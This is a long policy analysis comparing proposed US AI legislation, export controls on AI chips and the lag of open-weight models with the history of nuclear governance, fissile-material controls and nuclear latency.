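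ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive the country of medical advances and higher productivity. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Washington and Beijing to agree on limits, preferred "a more measured approach". Another common objection is that China would keep going while the United States stopped. Sanders answered by comparing the task to Cold War arms control, when Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, since a domestic law alone cannot stop other countries, as the Soviet bomb of 1949 showed.

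The idea of a special regulator also faces resistance. In early September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new agencies for AI alone, Forkast reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the effort, said policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Congress did treat atomic energy that way in 1946, but atomic bombs had destroyed two cities the year before, whereas Sanders and Casar want to regulate a technology that does not exist yet because they think it may be too late once it does.

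The bill was unlikely to pass Congress from the start. In November Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. The September bill uses the term once without defining it.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed something milder a year earlier. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have the energy secretary run a programme to test advanced AI systems. According to the bill tracker LegisTrack, developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A company that did not take part could not deploy its system, and would owe at least $1 million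 for each day it broke the rules. The energy secretary would also have to draw up options, including nationalisation, for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive.

| | Atomic energy law today | Sanders-Casar bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it controls** | Fissile material, reactors, weapons | Superintelligence, precursor traits, models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
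| **Who owns it** | The state owns weapons; companies may own reactors | Companies with a federal charter | Companies |
| **Secrecy** | Covers weapons knowledge from its creation | Not in the sponsors' summary | Companies disclose models to the government |
| **Condition for use** | Licence to build and run a reactor | Approval before public deployment | Participation in federal testing |
| **Main penalty** | At least 25 years for knowingly making a weapon | Up to 20 years; dissolution | Daily fines |

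The Department of Energy is a practical choice because testers can't tell whether a model reveals how to build a bomb unless they know the right answers, which are restricted data. Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear security agency since 2024 on such tests, which no company could design alone.

Having the Energy Department judge the safety of AI would also create a conflict of interest, because the department promotes the technology through the Genesis Mission, which it runs. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over the same conflict.

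### Licensing without a statute

Neither bill has become law, but the executive branch has controlled releases in other ways. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to service on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the national security law publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

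Export law is a powerful tool for controlling AI companies because a model available to the public online also has foreign users. It lets officials act within days, whereas Congress has debated AI for years and passed little. If a company is about to release something dangerous, that speed could matter more than procedure.

Still, a company that applies for a reactor licence can read the rules and challenge a refusal in court. AI companies have much less information. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without it, developers can't prepare to meet the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Anthropic had particular reason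 to worry about that, because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

### Ownership and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude models when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work.

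Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without human involvement, and that AI could turn scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It said the government was punishing it for stating these views. The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a contractor should not set further limits on military operations. It also argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was a security risk.

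The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

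The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a dispute like the one over Anthropic's refusal impossible, because no contractor could own a bomb and attach conditions to its use. Even before that, DuPont had no say over the bombing of Nagasaki. Anthropic's refusal was a modest version of an Andreessen Horowitz thought experiment, meant to sound absurd, in which Oppenheimer runs a private company and won't sell his two bombs.

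The appeals court's concern has some substance, because a company can update, restrict or switch off its model, while a bomb works without its manufacturer once the army has it. But most modern software suppliers have the same power, and the Pentagon buys from them. If it does not trust a supplier, it can buy from another without declaring the first a danger. On the question of principle, the Pentagon is right that voters elect the government but not Anthropic's management. Anthropic's supporters can reply that Congress has written few rules on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance, so a company's refusal may be the only check.

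The government could end such disputes by buying the companies, but that would be expensive. The state already owned the bomb factories in 1946 because it had paid for them, whereas private investors have paid for frontier AI. Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the largest AI companies give the public half their stock through a one-time tax. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports his estimate that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion. That implies the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year.

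The fund might pay every American more than $1,000 a year. But a government that owned half the industry and depended on its dividends would find it harder to order a pause like the one the Sanders-Casar bill begins with.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government may take over the operation of privately owned reactors and compensate their owners if Congress declares war or a national emergency. A similar rule for AI would leave companies in charge in normal times and establish in advance who would take control in a crisis.

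### Secrecy and software

The part of atomic energy law that would change AI research most is the rule that certain information is classified from the moment it is created. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that officials in the Biden administration considered applying it to AI. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said he had argued at meetings in Washington that May that nobody could control AI, because universities everywhere teach the mathematics behind it. By his account, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to this mathematics. He said they also expected two or three large companies to dominate the field under government protection, and advised him not to fund AI startups.

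Andreessen did not name the officials, and he had reason to dislike the administration's policy because his firm invests in AI startups. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, Biden's Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models for the time being rather than restricting them. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to classify the field, though an official might still have raised the idea in conversation.

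The idea would run into trouble in court. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, prepared an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act and persuaded a federal judge to block publication. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much of the same information. No higher court decided whether the government can own a citizen's ideas in this way. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about export rules for encryption software, that computer source code is protected speech. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers model weights.

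The weights are easier to protect than the mathematics, as long as they stay on a company's servers. Once a developer publishes them, a ban on possession becomes nearly unenforceable. Inspectors can detect plutonium with instruments, and stealing it leaves the owner with less, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Under the Sanders-Casar rule, anyone who kept an open-weight model with a precursor trait would also possess an illegal system, and many of them would be students and hobbyists unaware of the trait.

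Atomic law also had to deal with uncertain definitions. The 1954 Act names plutonium and enriched uranium, and lets the regulator add other materials that can sustain a chain reaction. Congress could let an AI regulator revise its list of dangerous abilities in the same way. But abilities are harder to measure than chain reactions, which physicists in any country can measure with the same result. Whether a model "greatly" accelerates research depends on the tasks, researchers and comparison the tester chooses, and a criminal court would need a precise answer before sending someone to prison. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because companies can count the operations used to train a model. However, the count doesn't measure the model's abilities, and developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less compute.

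## AI chips compared with fissile material

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). President Trump had recently eased a ban on such sales as part of trade talks with Beijing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could now sell China its H200 processor if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was more than two years old, and Nvidia kept its newer Blackwell chips for customers in the United States and allied countries.

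Chips are more like fissile material than like finished weapons, which Amodei compared them with, because they are an ingredient that is hard to make and that developers of frontier models need in large quantities. American export controls on chips rest on this idea, since Chinese companies that cannot get enough chips should fall behind in training the best models.

### The replies to Amodei

Amodei argued that the United States was many years ahead in making chips and was giving that lead away. He said the heads of Chinese AI companies openly blamed the chip embargo for holding them back. According to The American Bazaar, he also asked people to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", equivalent to 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, under one government's control. In the longer version of his remark in eWeek's *Davos 2026*, the seller of the nuclear weapons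 also brags that Boeing made the casings. Amodei was mocking the argument that the sales are good for America because an American company profits from them. He had a commercial interest in the ban because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, but he was also criticising a company that had just agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later called the comparison "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*, he said that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China already has in abundance. He thought research dialogue with China was safer than treating it as an enemy. Nvidia also argues that China will build its own alternatives if it cannot buy American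 chips. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if China already has all the chips it needs, it has little reason to buy Nvidia's or to rush to build its own.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had defended sales of older chips, arguing that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. He also questioned the motives of people who wanted tighter rules. In the week before Davos, a post on X blamed Trump's opponents for a bill on chip sales and singled out Amodei. Sacks replied "Correct" and did not address whether the chips were dangerous.

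The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2 the day after Amodei's remark. The bill would treat advanced chips like weapons in one respect, by giving Congress 30 days to block a licence to sell them to China, much as Congress can already review large arms sales.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying them. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban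 Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). By then lawmakers had become more worried about smuggled and rented chips, which no export licence covered.

### Why control of fissile material works

Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Five properties of these materials make that possible.

Nuclear bombs require fissile material, which is hard to make. It is also scarce, since only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and plutonium hardly exists in nature. Inspectors can detect fissile material because it gives off radiation and the plants that produce it leave traces that can be picked up on a cotton swab. They can also weigh it and compare what a plant received with what it still holds.

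The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, and both figures allow for losses during manufacture. Some experts consider these figures too high, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg of plutonium could be enough. Better design can reduce the amount needed only to a point, because in too small a mass, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the chain reaction dies out.

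Much of the control over nuclear material comes from supplier countries' limits on exports. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. Chip controls resemble this arrangement more than they resemble the IAEA, because they also depend on a few supplier countries following the same rules.

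### Chips on the same five tests

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Indispensable** | No bomb without it | Needed for frontier training, but more of a weaker chip can replace a better one |
| **Scarce** | Few civilian users need bomb-grade material | Companies buy millions a year, mostly for civilian work |
| **Hard to make** | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | One company sells the essential lithography machines, and one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips |
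| **Detectable** | Radiation and chemical traces | No radiation; large data centres are visible, single servers are not |
| **Countable** | By weight, at known sites | By serial number, but owners resell chips and rent them out remotely |

Chips do best on the third test. A country can enrich uranium with centrifuges of a half-century-old design, like those Pakistan built from plans stolen from the Netherlands, but no Chinese company has yet matched ASML's EUV machines. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can together cut off most of the supply.

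Chips become much harder to control once they are on the market. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

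The case that brought him there concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. It is accused of arranging for hundreds of thousands of advanced processors to reach China, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). American prosecutors are investigating. Huang lost his post in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia then reinstated him. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

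Remote rental of AI chips has no nuclear counterpart. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia, whereas a state needs physical possession of plutonium to make a bomb with it. Until November 2026, such rental was largely legal. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and the House passed his bill to close the gap, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported.

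### How many chips make a frontier model?

An IAEA inspector knows that 8 kg of missing plutonium is an emergency. An equivalent figure for chips would start from the size of a training run. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require federal testing. Suppose that each chip delivers about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 or H200, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

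number of chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶) ≈ 32,000

That is fewer than one in 150 of the five million chips sold. If the accusations against Megaspeed are true, it diverted enough chips for several such runs at once.

The figure also shows what is wrong with Amodei's comparison, because the danger of selling chips depends on how many are sold. A single nuclear weapon would matter a great deal to a state that had none, but a single H200 would make little difference. The Commerce Department's terms for the H200 set only a loose limit, allowing Chinese customers to buy up to half as many as American customers did.

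A state with half the plutonium it needs for a critical mass cannot build a bomb, but a developer with half of the 32,000 chips can still train the same model by running them for 180 days instead of 90. With 8,000 chips, training would take about a year. Longer runs bring more hardware failures and a model that is more out of date when it is released, but a shortage of chips mainly delays training.

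Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips needed. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, the 32,000 chips would become 16,000 after one year, 4,000 after three and 1,000 after five. A rival might reach these lower numbers sooner through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. Bomb designers have also reduced the material they need, since compressed plutonium sustains a chain reaction in a smaller mass, but practical limits on compression keep them from repeating such cuts year after year.

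Chip controls can still be useful as algorithms improve, because the leading developers use the better algorithms too, and with more chips they can train something stronger. The controls can therefore affect who is ahead for much longer than they can keep a rival from gaining any particular ability.

### From the Diffusion Framework to the rules of late 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the most ambitious attempt to ration chips as governments ration nuclear technology. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. Some two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. Each country in the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s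 through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for data-centre operators that met security conditions.

By the calculation above, 50,000 chips would be enough for one and a half training runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days. The cap would thus have kept a middle-tier country from competing with the largest American developers, but not from training a powerful model. The framework also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, much as nuclear law covers the weapon as well as the material.

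Middle-tier governments resented being ranked below other friends of the United States, and Nvidia objected to losing customers. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but none came for eighteen months. Meanwhile, officials negotiated with individual buyers and sometimes used chip exports to win partners.

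The withdrawn rule had written some older guidance into law, so it was unclear afterwards whether that guidance still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. Trump officials disagreed about whether such companies had ever been free to buy them without one, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

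A fuller replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provisions are:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in export law, at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 750 H100s or H200s.
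- Data centres that already provide that much must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company.
- Most of the Diffusion Framework is formally gone, including its classification for model weights.

The 750-chip threshold is the closest equivalent in American law to the IAEA's "significant quantity". It leaves a wide margin, since 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But if algorithms improved at the rate assumed above, in about five and a half years the same number of chips could reproduce the resulting model in 90 days. The IAEA has not had to lower its 8 kg threshold to keep up with advances in bomb design, although critics think it should be lower.

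The new rule also brings back a form of tiering, under which five countries in Southeast Asia and South America face more scrutiny than their neighbours. It no longer treats model weights as a controlled item, but officials can still use export law against models in other ways, as they did with Anthropic in June.

Officials have been less consistent about chips than about plutonium. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted limits because he feared raising trade tensions with China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for them. Trump said he understood both sides. The H200 decision was similarly ambiguous because it included a 25% fee, which makes sense for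 an export that is merely valuable but which no government would accept for plutonium.

Congress may now settle part of the argument. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them:

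| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; let Congress block other licences within 30 days |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules |

Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress had not yet voted on the package in early December.

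### The case for controlling compute

Proponents of using chips as a control point argue that they are easier to control than the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers of frontier models also need. People can copy data and algorithms and carry them out of the country on a laptop, and researchers can change jobs, but chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Among the works in Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues make this case in most detail, and Baker argues that hardware would also make an AI treaty about as verifiable as past nuclear ones. Sastry and colleagues adopt the nuclear approach of controlling an input, but not the specific nuclear rules. They accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing a model's weights undermines hardware controls.

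In one respect, chips could become easier to track than uranium or plutonium, because engineers can build a location check into a chip or its software. Nvidia has developed a tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, and announced in late November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. A determined owner might disable or spoof such a system, so officials would also need to visit data centres. The Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits" as one of several options. Rehman (2026), a blogger, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that operators could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit, a problem nuclear inspectors address by also arriving at short notice. The objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it in the detailed rules.

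### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that putting AI in a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) states that AI and nuclear technology are very different.

This objection to chip controls is strongest when applied to civilian demand. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, far below bomb grade, but chips have no separate civilian grade. The H200s that could train a dangerous model could also screen medical scans or recommend films, and a buyer can switch between these uses in an afternoon. Refusing to sell them to a country for safety reasons therefore also denies it much of the ordinary benefit of AI. That gives the country a strong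 reason to find another supplier or make its own chips, as China is trying to do.

A supporter of controls can answer that the best chips are a small part of the market and that few hospitals need 32,000 of them. Controls aimed at large clusters would leave most civilian users alone, and the November rule's threshold is a step in that direction. This answer works for training but less well once a model exists, because running the model for one user takes far fewer chips than training it did, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do so. By contrast, someone who steals a nuclear bomb needs more fissile material to build a second.

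No ingredient of AI passes all five tests. Chips are hard to make but have millions of legitimate buyers, and weights are essential for running a model but cost almost nothing to copy. Officials who control chips can therefore gain time, but they have to keep working to maintain the delay. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so its safeguards have no natural end. A smuggled chip is out of date within a few years, so smugglers have to keep getting more. This short useful life also explains why an 18-month ban, which would be absurd for plutonium, can be a serious proposal for Blackwell chips.

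## Nuclear latency and the speed of catching up in AI

Controls on plutonium and on chips both delay other countries, so their value depends on how long a determined country would need to catch up. Political scientists call the nuclear version of this nuclear latency. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines it as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its current level of technology if it chose to. Other countries took years to build a bomb after the United States did, while the best open-weight AI models trail the leading models by months. But matching a leader's test scores is easier than matching its capacity to run AI for millions of users.

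### Who could build a bomb

A state that wants a bomb has to obtain fissile material, turn it into a weapon and fit the weapon to a missile or aircraft. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) considers the first step by far the hardest, so he looks for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Countries with such programmes took about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of material. Only seven of the eighteen countries that have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges succeeded. Iran needed 21 years to reach a large-scale plant.

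*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015) counts 31 countries that gained the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to build them. Diplomats and campaigners often cite about 40, a number that Sagan traces to a misreading. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how but would still need fissile material, and people who quoted him left out that condition. One academic count for 1992, based on indicators such as steel, nitric acid and car production, reached 48 countries but omitted North Korea, which had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. A later index rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006.

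Estimates of the time needed vary just as much. A 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter judged that nine states, including Japan, West Germany and Sweden, had access to fissile material and could build a bomb within a year. It estimated that states with only a reactor would need four years and all others at least six. Of the nine, only South Africa built bombs, and it later dismantled them. Estimates also depend on the type of weapon. Outside observers often give Japan six months to a year, but an internal Japanese government study reportedly arrived at three to five years because it assumed a warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

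### Why most of them stopped

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and for many others the main obstacle is political. A bomb programme is expensive, invites sanctions and can drive away allies. When South Korea sought a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador urged Washington to warn Seoul that the whole security relationship was at risk. American protection also gave South Korea, Japan and West Germany less need for a bomb, and the Nonproliferation Treaty offered countries benefits in return for not building one. Domestic rivalries can also hold a programme back. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, gave his nuclear programme little money in the 1960s, partly because the man in charge of it was an ally of his chief rival.

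A state can also get some of the benefits of a bomb without building one. It can threaten to arm if a rival does, as Nasser did in 1961 over Israel. It can let an enemy realize that a long war would give it time to build a bomb and use it. Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has one. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander feared that Iraq might. Delay weakens all of these threats, because the state may lose the war before it has a weapon. Fuhrmann expects them to work best when rivals know about the enrichment or reprocessing plant and the stakes are high enough to make the threat believable. A state that threatens to arm must also convince its rivals that it will otherwise hold back, since they gain nothing from restraint if it will build the bomb anyway.

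The same plants can provoke an attack. Fuhrmann reports 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive strike on another country's nuclear plants. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because its prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Iraq would soon have bombs. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear latency mainly caused instability, with each state hurrying to arm before its rivals could.

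### Years for the bomb, months for the model

Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and Z.ai (GLM-5.3) now make the best open-weight models. The table compares how far these models trail the best closed models with how long other countries took to test a nuclear weapon after the first American test.

| Follower | Date | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, first atomic test | August 1949 | 49 months |
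| Britain, first atomic test | October 1952 | 87 months |
| France, first atomic test | February 1960 | 175 months |
| China, first atomic test | October 1964 | 231 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months |

The nuclear figures measure the time between countries' first tests, so they include years in which a country was not trying to build a bomb. Britain decided to build one only in January 1947 and tested it less than six years later. China decided in 1955 and took less than ten years. The figures also reflect outside help, which Sagan notes every nuclear-armed state has had, whether from foreign scientists, allies or spies. AI developers have all been working at the same time and with plenty of money. Part of the difference between the nuclear and AI lags therefore reflects effort rather than the difficulty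 of the technology.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

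Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* drew on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. On a general index from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. None of these figures directly compares China with the United States, because they leave out any closed models that Chinese companies or the Chinese state may have.

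The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which applies the same kind of look-back to a narrower Epoch AI index. On that index, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

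A lag in months does not measure how much harm the follower can already do. A criminal who can hack a browser with the follower's model has little reason to care that a better closed model exists. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

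### How the ability spreads

AI capability spreads in some of the same ways that nuclear capability did. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project that showed other countries which approaches were worth trying. Google researchers likewise published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Knowledge also spreads when people move. British scientists went home from Los Alamos and built a British bomb, and AI engineers take unpublished know-how with them when they change employers.

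Stolen AI model weights are more useful to a thief than stolen nuclear bomb designs were. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after Klaus Fuchs gave it a bomb design, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run the model. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on a public forum.

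Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger one's answers, has no close nuclear counterpart. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had found signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it has to show its answers to the customers who buy them. Cold War scientists learned something about foreign bombs by analysing the fallout from tests, but this gave them clues to their design, not a working weapon. A distilled model tends to lag behind the original, because the original has to exist first. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed ones keep mastering new and more valuable tasks.

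The open release of AI model weights is the biggest departure from nuclear history. The bomb spread to one country at a time, and each new owner had good reason to stop the next country from getting it. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and then withheld it, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold bomb designs to a few customers. No government has ever offered a finished weapon to everyone. When Moonshot publishes its weights, any country with enough chips can run a model about three months behind the frontier, even if it has never trained a model itself.

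### Models spread faster than the power to run them

These short lags are strong evidence against an AI monopoly like the one the United States had in atomic weapons until 1949. Even a government that guarded its own model weights perfectly would probably face foreign models of similar ability within a year. But the United States was still far ahead when its atomic monopoly ended, with well over a hundred bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first.

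Compute could have a similar effect in AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that America's more important advantage was the number and quality of its chips. A country with more chips can run more copies of the same model to serve customers, write software or search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

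Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the difference for one site, the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images, because a building's cooling limits how much power its computers can use. This gave a total of 286 megawatts for four densely cooled buildings. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The three buildings already in use probably hold about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent in performance to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

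The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. It also covers only one campus, and two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. But national figures show a similar imbalance. According to Bogaart and colleagues' summary, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. None of these figures includes the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

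China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity than in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind and finds more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. If Chinese companies could get enough good chips, they would have somewhere to put many of them, so the American advantage depends heavily on the chip controls and on Huawei's production difficulties.

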